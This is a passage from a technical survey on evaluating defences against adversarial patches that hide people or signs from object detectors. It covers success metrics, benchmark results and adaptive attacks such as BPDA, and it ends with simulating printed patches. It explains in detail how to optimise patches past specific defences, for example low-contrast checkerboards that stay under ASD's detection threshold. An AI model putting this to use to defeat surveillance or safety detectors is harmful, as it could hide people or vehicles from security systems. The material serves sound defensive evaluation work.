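Adding patches usually adds area, so the effect of the number of patches is hard to isolate. In tests by Hingun and colleagues, an ordinary Faster R-CNN missed 22.4% of signs carrying one 10-by-20-inch patch and 50.0% of signs carrying two, but the second patch also doubled the attacker's area. To study the number alone, an evaluator should divide a fixed total area between the patches, as Xiang and colleagues did for ObjectSeeker.

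Patches should also appear away from the target. A detector trained on patched objects may learn that a patch means an object is present, which would improve its score on a test that puts patches only on objects. Hingun and colleagues may have seen this in an adversarially trained version of the detector DINO. It missed 9.4% of signs without patches but only 1.8% of signs with small ones, and they suspect it overfitted to the patches. Bayer and colleagues place a patch on about half of the people and may also put a copy at a random position in the image, so a patch is a less reliable clue that a person is present.

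When only some people carry patches, the evaluator should score those people separately. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people without patches and 20% of people with them. If half of the people carry patches, overall recall is 57.5%, which makes the attack look much weaker than it is.

A test should include naturalistic patches as well as unconstrained ones. It should also account for image quality. Kumar and Agarwal found that adding random noise to the pictures raised the success rate of patches against one image classifier from 46% to 78%.

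### What counts as a successful attack

ASR figures from different papers are often not comparable because the papers define success differently. For the person whose score falls from 0.82 to 0.31 while the box stays in place, the attack succeeds under the rule used by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) sets the detector's threshold at 0.3, so the person is still detected and the attack fails. That paper also counts a success only if the total patch area stays under a stated limit. The attack also fails under the rule used by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, which requires the score to fall by at least 0.25 and to end at 0.10 or lower.

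Even a stated success criterion needs checking against the results. For Faster R-CNN, MohajerAnsari and colleagues report success on 89.7% of images and a confidence drop of 0.075. If that drop is a mean or median over all images, it is hard to reconcile with a rule that every success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

The confidence threshold can decide the outcome of a test. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), which studies noise over the whole image, gives an example in which a detector found no objects after the attack at a threshold of 0.50 but still found some at 0.25. If the deployed system has a threshold, the evaluator should use it. Otherwise, the evaluator can follow Hingun and colleagues, who chose the threshold with the best F1 score on a separate set of validation images.

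Whichever threshold the evaluator picks, they should fix it before the attack and report false detections alongside ASR. A developer can lower the ASR of hiding attacks by lowering the threshold, but this also increases false detections.

### Failures that happen without an attack

Detectors miss some objects even in clean images. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), which tested patterns on screens attached to a car, defines attack success rate (ASR) as the share of video frames in which the detector does not report a car. This includes any frames in which the detector would have missed the car without the attack.

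The simplest correction is to subtract the failure rate measured without a patch. This can change which detector looks weakest. With a 10-inch patch, Hingun and colleagues found that the detector YOLOF missed 33.7% of signs and DINO missed 32.0%. Without a patch, YOLOF missed 18.5% and DINO 14.1%. The patch therefore added 15.2 percentage points for YOLOF and 17.9 for DINO, so it affected DINO more, even though DINO missed fewer signs with the patch present.

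Hingun and colleagues' own definition of ASR counts only objects that the detector finds in the clean image:

ASR = objects found without the patch and missed with it / objects found without the patch

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 people in clean images and 40 under attack. Subtraction gives a difference of 30 percentage points. If the original 10 are still among the 40, the attack has hidden 30 of the 90 people detected in clean images, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 33%. But a patch can occasionally make the detector detect someone it had missed. If it now detects 4 of the original 10, the attack has hidden 34 of the 90, and ASR is 38%. Subtraction still gives 30 points because the 4 new detections offset 4 of the 34 losses.

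When the evaluator compares defences, this formula can favour the one that finds fewer people. Suppose defence A finds 90 people in clean images and still finds 60 of them under attack, for an ASR of 33%. Defence B finds only the 60 easiest people in clean images and still finds 54 of them under attack, for an ASR of 10%. Defence B has the lower ASR, yet it finds fewer people both with and without an attack. To avoid this, the evaluator can use the same list of people for every defence, namely those the undefended detector found in the clean images.

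Another correction is to treat the detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, as Thys and colleagues did for pedestrians and *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) does for aerial images. This hides how good the detector was to begin with. If it had mistaken a bush for a person, losing that false box would count as damage.

Evaluating appearing attacks requires a rule for deciding which false boxes the patch caused. *APRICOT* (2019), which introduced the photographs of printed patches mentioned earlier, attributes a box to the patch if it scores above 0.30 and its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10. The overlap requirement is low because a patch can produce many small boxes. The rule discards boxes more than twice the size of the patch, so that a box around a bench is not attributed to a patch on the bench.

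Liu and colleagues used a similar rule that also required the detector to output the class the patch was designed to produce. Segment and Complete cut the attack success rate on these photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%, a relative reduction of 73%. However, the attackers had made the patches for other detectors, and about 92% of the attempts failed without a defence.

### Clean performance

The three trained locators in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark hardly changed AP on clean images. It averaged 92.70% without a defence, 92.70% with SAC, 92.69% with Ad-YOLO and 92.68% with NAPGuard. A score like SAC's is desirable, but it doesn't show that the defence stops attacks, because a defence that did nothing would get the same score.

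A defence can reduce one detector's accuracy by more than its average effect across detectors. NutNet lowered clean AP by 3.3 points on average, but Zheng and colleagues report a fall from 95.58% to 87.20% on YOLOv7. An operator needs the figure for their own detector, measured on images from their own camera, including some that show harmless posters and patterned clothes.

How much accuracy a defence can acceptably lose on images without a patch depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence makes the detector miss one extra person in every 100 without a patch, but recovers 60 of every 100 who carry one. If one person in 10,000 carries a patch, then among a million people the defence recovers 60 carriers and misses about 10,000 others. It is worthwhile only if missing a carrier is more than about 170 times as bad as missing somebody else. That may be true at the gate of a secure building,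 but it is unlikely for a system that counts shoppers. For a defence that rejects suspicious images instead of repairing them, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the same trade-off over a range of rejection thresholds.

### The benchmark of Zheng and colleagues

Developers of defences usually choose their own patches, patch sizes and detectors, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested 11 defences, nine empirical and two certified, under common settings. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and put each patch into 1,000 images from INRIA and COCO. These 94,000 images form the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person. For appearing attacks, they put patches 30 to 80 pixels long at random places in images without people.

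Of the 94 patches, 55 come from two families of attack. Eight methods supply 88 of the patches, with each method contributing one patch per detector. Three of these methods are versions of T-SEA that differ in how they update the patch, and two others are versions of the same texture attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little to a test.

The table gives person AP@0.5 under hiding attacks for five of the defences. The mean covers the eleven detectors, and the minimum is the lowest score in the main results for any detector and attack.

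| Defence | Mean | Minimum | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
| LGS (modified) | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |

The mean scores of the top three defences are within 0.59 points of each other, but their minimums differ by 14.8 points, and NAPGuard ranks ahead of PAD by minimum. The minimum is more relevant to security because an attacker who can find out which detector and defence are in use will look for the weakest combination. Even the minimum is optimistic, because these patches were not adapted to the defences.

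The minimum also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. SAC scored 4.17% against AdvCloak, far below its listed minimum of 20.62%, so the listed minimums apparently exclude that attack. Including it would not change the minimums for the top three, which all scored above them against AdvCloak.

Even NutNet, the defence with the best mean, can lower AP under attack on an individual detector. On YOLOv7, AP under attack averaged 65.14% without a defence and 63.66% with NutNet. The patches were relatively weak against YOLOv7, and NutNet reduced the detector's clean performance by more than eight points.

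The gain from a defence is less certain than the ranking. Zheng and colleagues give an undefended mean of 30.74%, which implies that SAC gained 30 points on average. But in their individual results for five of the eight main attacks, SAC gained at most 18.48 points, and almost nothing against two. The undefended mean may cover a different mix of attacks from the defended means, so comparing defences with one another is safer than quoting their gains over 30.74%.

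The benchmark fixes several choices that may not suit an operator. It targets only people, so it gives little guidance on traffic signs or vehicles. It resizes or pads every image to 416 by 416 pixels, which removes detail from distant people and their patches. Under the rule of 0.2 times the diagonal, a person 17 pixels wide and 42 pixels tall has a patch only 9 pixels wide. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, the same patch would be 28 pixels wide and could show much more of its pattern. The main results come from digital overlays, supplemented by a smaller camera trial. Zheng and colleagues plot ASR for each defence without stating the score threshold or IoU that defines a success, so AP is the better figure to cite.

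### Reporting each attack separately

Averages over attacks have the same problem as averages over detectors. Zhang, Chang and colleagues added several defences to a Faster R-CNN that was already adversarially trained (AT), and adapted the attacks to each defence. The table gives AP@0.5 for three of the combinations. AdvPatch and AdvTshirt are patches, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes.

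| Attack | NAPGuard+AT | LGS+AT | ASD+AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 82.13% | 63.27% | 88.00% |
| AdvTshirt | 36.84% | 35.41% | 62.04% |
| AdvTexture | 27.57% | 44.63% | 70.08% |
| AdvCaT | 41.31% | 44.10% | 54.64% |
| Mean of these four | 46.96% | 46.85% | 68.69% |
| Mean with two faint-noise attacks added | 62.64% | 62.32% | 77.11% |

NAPGuard and LGS have nearly the same mean, but NAPGuard does much better against a patch on cardboard and LGS does much better against AdvTexture. The means alone would give an operator no reason to prefer either.

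The last row includes two attacks that add faint noise to the whole image, which is the kind of change the detector had been trained to resist. With no defence beyond that training, AP under these attacks was above 93%. Including them raises every mean by 8 to 16 points but provides almost no information about printed patterns. For a buyer worried about physical attacks, the most useful figures for ASD+AT are the mean of 68.69% and the worst result of 54.64%, not the overall mean of 77.11%.

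Yuan and Zhang argue for reporting the range of viewpoints and distances at which a patch works, instead of one attack success rate (ASR) for all viewing conditions.

Reporting recall under the single worst attack on the whole test set can still understate the risk. Suppose patch A hides 30 of 100 people and patch B hides a different 30. Recall under either patch is 70%, but an attacker who can predict which patch will work for a given person and place could hide all 60, leaving 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst attack for each example before averaging, which gives 40% here. This suits an attacker who can study the site and choose a patch in advance. The single-attack figure is more realistic for someone who wears one printed shirt all day.

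### Why finding the patch is a poor measure of protection

The defence that locates patches most accurately may not be the one that best prevents attacks. In the results of Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet had the lowest ASR despite being only average at locating them. Some developers nevertheless judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches, which is convenient because the evaluator knows where the patch is and doesn't need to run the object detector.

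The mismatch is larger for some attacks. Against the naturalistic DM-NAP patches, NAPGuard's masks had an overlap score of 35.01% and raised person AP by 2.78 points. PAD's masks scored only 18.60% but raised AP by 13.36 points. Against T-SEA, PAD and SAC had similar overlap scores of 23.88% and 21.22%, yet AP was 73.55% with PAD and 48.79% with SAC.

The overlap score counts all wrong pixels equally, although their effects on the detector differ. A mask that extends onto an empty wall lowers the score but may do no harm, while the same number of extra pixels over someone's head could hide that person from the detector. A mask that misses part of the patch may still disrupt the pattern enough to restore the detection.

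Zheng and colleagues found that defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected person detection from them less well. One likely reason is that a perfect mask over a large patch also removes much of the person. For the standing person with a 78-pixel patch, the mask would cover a quarter of the bounding box.

If an evaluator does report overlap, the method of averaging matters. In each image, let TP be the number of patch pixels that the mask covers, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other pixels it covers. The IoU of the mask with the patch is TP / (TP + FP + FN). Zheng and colleagues combine the images in two ways:

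- SmIoU adds up the pixels from all images first and then computes one IoU.
- NmIoU computes the IoU of each image and then averages the results.

Suppose one image has a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and another has a patch of 20 by 20. A defence masks 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels in the large patch, misses the small one and masks nothing else. SmIoU is 9,000 / 10,400, or 0.87, while NmIoU is (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. SmIoU is high even though the defence failed in one of the two images, because the large patch dominates the score.

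Comparing SmIoU with NmIoU is not a reliable way to tell whether a defence mistakes background for patches. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a lower SmIoU reveals this mistake, which PAD makes. But if a defence masks the small patch perfectly, misses the large one and masks no background, SmIoU is 400 / 10,400, or 0.04, and NmIoU is 0.50. The rule also fails for NutNet, which they say tends to mask background, because its SmIoU is higher than its NmIoU.

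Two separate figures would be easier to interpret: the share of the patch that the mask misses, and the share of the person outside the patch that the mask covers. Both help explain why a defence failed, but the evaluator still has to run the detector to find out whether it failed.

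## Attacking the defence with full knowledge of it

A low attack success rate may mean that the defence works or that the attack was weak. An evaluator who uses only patches designed against the undefended detector cannot tell which. The remedy is to optimise the patch against the detector and the defence together, as a well-informed attacker would.

### How adaptive testing became the standard

Researchers learned this from image classifiers, mostly by studying attacks that add faint noise. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had all claimed that their defences withstood attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Attackers use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel to strengthen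 the attack, and these defences made it missing, random or misleading without removing the harmful inputs. Athalye and colleagues got around this and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training.

Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist the following year. They based it on Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They regard resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum, which gives no evidence of how the defence will handle later attacks.

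Developers took up the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the same researchers got past all thirteen recent defences they tested, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the resulting guidelines with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gain attention.

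The success rates in these papers are weak evidence about patches on detectors, but the methods still apply. Whether a gradient is useful depends on the defence's operations, not the shape of the attack.

### Optimising through the whole system

The simplest adaptive attack keeps the usual patch objective but measures the detector's output after the defence has acted. If g is the defence and r stands for any random choices it makes, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

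average over x, t and r of D(g(A(x, p, t), r)) + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

If every step of g has a usable gradient, an attacker can use ordinary software to optimise the patch through g. Tramèr and colleagues advise trying this first, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried.

Many masking defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence gives each region a suspicion score s and blacks out the region if s is above 0.5. If a small change to the patch lowers s from 0.60 to 0.59, the region stays black and the detector's output doesn't change. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't indicate how to improve the patch.

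Athalye and colleagues get around this with a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the output. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the hard step with a smooth one of similar shape, such as

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5)))

Here m is the strength of the mask. At s = 0.60, m is 0.73 and its slope is 10 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 2. Lowering s by 0.01 therefore appears to weaken the mask by about 0.02, and the optimiser can keep lowering s until it falls below 0.5 and the real defence stops masking. In Athalye and colleagues' experiments, using the smooth version on both passes worked far less well or not at all.

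The simplest form of BPDA computes the backward pass as if the defence returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable for a filter that barely alters the image, but a poor fit for a defence that blacks out the patch, because the gradient then contains no information about how to avoid the mask. Zhang, Chang and colleagues used this shortcut against Segment and Complete (SAC) and Jedi, but attacked NAPGuard by adding its patch locator's output to the objective. On an ordinary Faster R-CNN, AP under the adaptive AdvPatch attack was 64.40% with Jedi, 57.72% with SAC and 47.00% with NAPGuard. NAPGuard's AP may have been the lowest partly because the attack on it was better. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack from the SAC paper and found SAC easy to bypass.

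Gradients are also hard to use when a defence runs a network many times in succession, as a diffusion model does. The gradient has to pass back through every run and can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by optimising the input of a generator instead of optimising pixels directly. The generator is chosen so that the defence would leave its pictures unchanged, so the gradient does not have to pass through the defence.

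### Averaging over the defence's random choices

With a randomised defence, the gradient from a single run can point the wrong way. Suppose brightening one pixel of the patch lowers the detector's score for the person by 3 points under one random choice and raises it by 1 point under another, equally likely one. An attacker who samples only the second would darken the pixel, but averaging the two effects shows that brightening it gives an expected drop of 1 point.

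Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking the defence with its random choice fixed. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness. A huge number of possible choices may give little extra protection, since an input that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest.

Averaging over a defence's randomness does not help if the attacker is pursuing the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied flagged images whose class scores shifted suspiciously under random noise, and its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The developers had tried an attack that averaged over the noise, but it had little success and still pushed the classifier towards unusually high confidence, which helped the defence detect it. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the class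 scores resemble those of an ordinary picture from another class. In the version with one source of noise, detection fell to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the noise. A patch meant to hide a person could similarly make the detector's internal values resemble those for the same scene with nobody in it.

### Penalties, blind spots and transfer

If an attack through the whole system makes no progress, the attacker can add a penalty for whatever triggers the defence. Zheng and colleagues did this for Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard by including the defence's output in the objective, and for Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) by rewarding smooth patches. Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms unless they are necessary. The optimiser may reduce the penalty by producing a patch that no longer hides anyone.

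The evaluator can reduce this risk by trying several weights for the penalty, starting close to zero, and by making the penalty zero once the defence no longer flags the patch. With a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of max(0, s − 0.5) is 0.10 at s = 0.60 and zero at s = 0.45, so making an unflagged patch less suspicious does not reduce the penalty further.

Another approach is to search only among patterns the defence cannot flag. An attack may also work better if the defence does flag the patch. For example, a patch that enlarged PAD's rough outline of suspected pixels to cover most of the wearer could make PAD erase the person. A penalty for triggering the mask would steer the optimiser away from this attack, so at least one test without the penalty is worth running.

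Another useful check is a transfer attack, which tests the defence with patches made for other systems. Carlini and colleagues suggest making the patches against a model as similar as possible to the defended one, or against several models at once. A successful attack exposes a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so a failed one is poor evidence that the defence is strong.

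### Three attacks on Adversarial Spectrum Defense

Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which blurs areas of strong local contrast, against three adaptive versions of AdvPatch. The first optimised the patch through the mask and the detector together, which was possible because blurring has a usable gradient. The second added a penalty for large wavelet coefficients, which ASD uses to measure contrast. The third limited the patch's pixel values to a range as wide as ASD's detection threshold, 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN with ASD, with and without adversarial training (AT).

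| Attack | ASD alone | ASD+AT |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 83.75% | 93.21% |
| Through the whole system | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| Penalty on wavelet coefficients | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| Limited brightness range | 58.78% | 92.71% |

The limited range keeps pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585. A checkerboard has the strongest contrast possible within those limits. In one block of 2 by 2 pixels, the top row is a = 0.585 and b = 0.415, and the bottom row is c = 0.415 and d = 0.585. The three details are:

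- horizontal = (0.415 + 0.585 − 0.585 − 0.415) / 2 = 0
- vertical = (0.415 + 0.585 − 0.585 − 0.415) / 2 = 0
- diagonal = (0.585 + 0.585 − 0.415 − 0.415) / 2 = 0.17

The combined strength is √(0² + 0² + 0.17²) = 0.17. ASD flags a region only if its strength is above 0.17, so it misses the pattern. No other block in this range can exceed 0.17 either, because the squared strength equals the sum of the squared differences from the block's mean, which is at most 4 × 0.085² = 0.17². At each coarser level, the largest possible contrast and the threshold both double. Only the edge of the patch, where it meets clothing of a different brightness, can trigger the mask.

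These dull, greyish patches hid many people from the ordinary detector but had little effect on the detector with adversarial training. This is better evidence for the defence than it may seem, because the patches were stronger than the noise used in training. They varied by about 22 steps on either side of mid-grey on the 0-to-255 scale, while the training noise changed pixels by up to 8 steps.

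The most damaging attack differed between the two versions. If Zhang, Chang and colleagues had chosen the most damaging attack on ASD alone and reused it on ASD+AT, they would have reported 92.71% instead of 88.00%.

The limited-range attack could probably be made stronger by limiting only the grey values. It limited the pixel values themselves, which ruled out different colours of equal brightness that ASD's mask cannot tell apart. A common conversion to grey adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. An orange-red with values of 1, 0.30 and 0 and a green with values of 0, 0.81 and 0 both become a grey of about 0.475, so an attacker could use both colours and have far more contrast.

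### The same defence against other patches and clothing

Zhang, Chang and colleagues also compared ASD+AT with adversarial training alone on three detectors. They adapted every attack to the system under test and reported the most damaging version of the attacks on ASD. The first two attacks use patches, and the last two cover the clothes.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, AT | Faster R-CNN, ASD+AT | FCOS, AT | FCOS, ASD+AT | YOLOv8, AT | YOLOv8, ASD+AT |
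|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 55.46% | 88.00% | 30.54% | 77.52% | 38.32% | 60.49% |
| AdvTshirt | 9.59% | 62.04% | 7.17% | 49.02% | 43.50% | 50.38% |
| AdvTexture | 29.08% | 70.08% | 30.07% | 66.60% | 57.39% | 67.29% |
| AdvCaT | 39.59% | 54.64% | 18.33% | 31.77% | 51.42% | 53.07% |

On Faster R-CNN, ASD raises AP by between 33 and 52 points against the first three attacks but by only 15 against AdvCaT, to 54.64%. AdvCaT uses four camouflage colours, so it has less contrast for the mask to detect. Without adversarial training, ASD's AP against AdvCaT is 4.71%. On YOLOv8, ASD raises AP against AdvCaT by less than two points, and LGS with adversarial training does better, at 60.42%.

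LGS results can also differ widely between adaptive and non-adaptive tests. In the non-adaptive benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, a modified LGS raised mean AP on Faster R-CNN from 46.37% to 80.55%. In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' adaptive tests on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, AP under AdvPatch was 36.99% with no defence and 24.76% with LGS. The versions of LGS and the mixes of attacks differ, but those differences don't plausibly explain why LGS raised AP by 34 points in one study and lowered it by 12 in the other.

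Another result suggests that one of the baseline attacks was too weak. Under AdvTshirt, the YOLOv8 with adversarial training scored 43.50% by itself but only 22.20% with SAC added. SAC hardly changes clean performance on this detector, so it probably masks very little. The adaptive attack on SAC also ignored the mask when computing gradients, so it was nearly the same as attacking the detector alone. If SAC does mask very little, the patches that gave 22.20% would probably work about as well without it, and 43.50% overstates what adversarial training achieves.

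An evaluator can settle such a question with little extra work by running every patch from every test against every version of the system and reporting each version's lowest score.

### A penalty that spoiled the attack on DisPatch

DisPatch repaints the image and replaces the pixels that change most. Ma and colleagues report that it withstands adaptive attacks. Their attack added a penalty, with weight α, for the average colour difference between the patch and its repainted version, because a patch that changes little when repainted is more likely to stay in the image. The table gives mAP@0.5 for YOLOv3 on INRIA.

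| α | AdvPatch, no defence | AdvPatch, DisPatch | Naturalistic patch, no defence | Naturalistic patch, DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-adaptive) | 49.8% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.1% | 90.8% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 90.4% | 82.6% | 86.8% |

The columns without a defence show that the penalty weakened the patches. The undefended detector scored 91.0% on clean images. The ordinary AdvPatch cut this by 41 points, but with even the smallest penalty, the drop was only 15 points. As α grew, DisPatch flagged less of the patch, so the penalty did help patches evade the mask. But by then the patches had lost most of their ability to hide people, so withstanding them proves little about DisPatch.

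The attacker only needs to beat the defended detector, so an adaptive patch doesn't have to work on the undefended one. But these adaptive patches did worse than the non-adaptive patch on both detectors.

Ma and colleagues found that the gradients of the two terms pointed in opposing directions almost throughout the optimisation, and that neither term had settled after 5,000 steps. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the penalty was badly chosen. They cite a similar observation about NutNet, yet Zheng and colleagues found NutNet more susceptible to adaptive attacks than the diffusion-based DIFFender, so conflicting gradients do not guarantee robustness.

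The penalty is also stricter than the attacker needs. If DisPatch's two groups of pixels centre on changes of 0.05 and 0.35, the dividing line is halfway, at 0.20. A patch pixel that changes by 0.15 is already safe, but the penalty keeps pushing its change towards zero at the expense of the attack. The patch might also succeed despite being repainted, since traces of a large patch can survive.

A more informative test would drop the penalty and optimise the detector's final output through the repainting. DisPatch uses only five diffusion steps by default, so computing gradients through them may be practical. The evaluator would average over several random repaintings and use BPDA for the grouping step. If that failed, they could add a penalty that has a weight far below 0.5 and stops at the dividing line.

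### Does a hard-to-obtain gradient protect PAD and DIFFender?

Zheng and colleagues attacked nine empirical defences adaptively and concluded that PAD and DIFFender were among the more resistant. They attribute PAD's resistance to its use of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which makes gradient-based optimisation hard, and to its reliance on differences in meaning between the patch and its surroundings. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. They plot the results without giving the scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

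Athalye and colleagues warned about defences that make gradients hard to obtain. Obstructing the gradient makes harmful patches harder to find by one method, but it doesn't reduce their number. Tramèr and colleagues broke an extreme example, a defence that kept only the largest values in each layer of a classifier, so that the output jumped unpredictably after tiny changes to the input. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a usable direction for the attack by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

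The attacks on PAD and DIFFender do not rule out a similar result. Because Zheng and colleagues could not trace PAD's gradients, they constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings. They describe no attempt to approximate the gradients, attack PAD through repeated queries or transfer patches from a similar defence. The constraint may also have weakened the patch, as the penalty did with DisPatch. They repeated the DIFFender paper's adaptive attack on their partly rebuilt version of that defence.

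Several further tests would help to decide whether PAD is robust:

- Train a small network to predict PAD's masks. Run the real PAD on the forward pass and use the small network for the gradient on the backward pass.
- Attack with a method that needs only boxes and scores, such as the one by MohajerAnsari and colleagues.
- Make patches against a simplified PAD without SAM, then try them on the full version.
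- Test the constrained patches with PAD switched off, to check that they still hide people.

The second test would be slow. Carlini and colleagues say that query-based attacks may need over 100,000 queries. At about 30 seconds per image, 100,000 runs of PAD would take about 35 days on one machine. An attacker with more machines or a faster copy of PAD would not face that limit. To save time, an evaluator might use a smaller version of SAM for the search and the full version for the final check.

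An evaluator attacking DIFFender would naturally start by fixing the random seed. If the attack then succeeds, averaging over many seeds will show how much protection the randomness gives. If it still fails, randomness is not the cause, and the evaluator should look for a fault in the attack or an obstructed gradient elsewhere in the diffusion model.

If one of these attacks brings AP close to the undefended level, the defence appeared resistant because the search was difficult. The claim of robustness is much more credible if all of the attacks run to convergence, pass the checks below and still fail.

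Zheng and colleagues explain Jedi's relative resistance differently. They argue that a patch needs high entropy to work, so an attacker who lowers its entropy to evade Jedi also weakens it. This may hold only for small patches. Jedi's developers linked the need for high entropy to a patch's small area, and an attacker who covers a shirt and trousers has a much larger area to use. In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' adaptive tests on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, Jedi scored 64.40% against AdvPatch but 2.30% against AdvTexture and 0.70% against AdvCaT.

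### Signs that an attack has failed

The checks below come mainly from Athalye and colleagues and from Carlini and colleagues, adapted to patches. Each compares results that should fall in a known order if the attack works properly.

- **The adaptive attack does worse than the non-adaptive one.** An attacker who knows the defence could always reuse the old patch, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. The published attack on DisPatch fails this check. The best attacks on ASD pass it, with AP falling from 83.75% to 58.78% for ASD alone and from 93.21% to 88.00% with adversarial training.
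- **Many optimisation steps do no better than one.** The optimiser is probably stuck or following a useless gradient. The evaluator should plot success against the number of steps. If doubling the steps at the end still improves the attack, it needs to run for longer. If doubling makes no difference after a clear improvement, the attack has probably converged, which is a good sign.
- **A very large patch does not cause a collapse.** A hiding patch that covers the whole person should always succeed, if only by blocking the view. If AP stays high, the attack or the scoring is faulty. Success should also rise steadily with size. Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch on larger patches, but these were non-adaptive and the largest had a side of 0.3 times the box's diagonal, so the test doesn't show where the defence collapses.
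- **Random search or an attack by query does better than a gradient attack.** An attacker with the gradient has more information, so this result suggests that the gradient is obstructed. The comparison should cover individual images as well as averages.
- **The attack fails on an easier target.** It should succeed on the same detector with the defence removed, or on a similar defence that other researchers have already broken. Otherwise the attack itself may never work on anything.

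If a check fails, evaluators need a better attack before they can draw conclusions about the defence. Passing every check does not prove that the defence is secure, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole list.

The evaluator should publish the lowest score along with each attack's objective, number of steps, penalty weights and number of random samples, and release the patches and code so that others can check the result. Independent checks are rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers on defences, only one paper set out to re-evaluate existing defences.

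## Simulating a printed patch realistically

Most of the scores so far come from digitally overlaid patches. A camera filming a printed patch records something different, and both the defence and the detector respond to that recording. Even an attack adapted perfectly to a defence can therefore be tested on images that differ from what a camera would record.

### What a digital overlay gets wrong

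A simple overlay resizes the patch, rotates it within the plane of the image and perhaps changes its brightness, but keeps it square. A real patch also turns away from the camera. A patch that is 52 pixels wide when it faces the camera is only about 26 pixels wide at an angle of 60 degrees, and its far edge looks shorter than its near edge.

A real patch worn on a coat also bends with the fabric, turns with the wearer and can be partly hidden by an arm. It is in the same light as its surroundings, whereas an overlay can put a fully bright patch on a person standing in a dark doorway.

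A camera records less of a patch's detail from farther away. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studies printed decals on vehicle roofs seen from above. The decal is 2 metres wide and has 256 by 256 elements. If each image pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the decal is 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages about seven rows and seven columns of the pattern. Software that shrinks the patch by keeping every seventh element, without averaging, would preserve contrast that the camera could not record at that distance.

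Printing changes the colours, and so does the camera, which adjusts exposure, sharpens edges and compresses the file. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of patch attacks on models that control robots, the researchers corrected for these changes by printing a board of reference colours, photographing it and training a small network to predict how each digital colour would look in the photograph. The correction covers the printer, the camera and the light together, so it may not hold if any of them changes.

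### REAP: patches on photographs of real signs

REAP, the traffic-sign benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, was the first large benchmark to address several of these errors. It appeared in 2022 with 11 groups of signs, and a 2023 revision added a version with 100 classes. REAP adds artificial patches to 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs, so the signs, backgrounds and weather are real.

For each sign, software traces the outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and picks four reference points, such as the corners of a square sign. Hingun and colleagues checked the results by eye and corrected mistakes. Matching the four points to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign gives a perspective transform, which moves a point (x, y) on the drawing to this position in the photograph:

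( (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1), (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1) )

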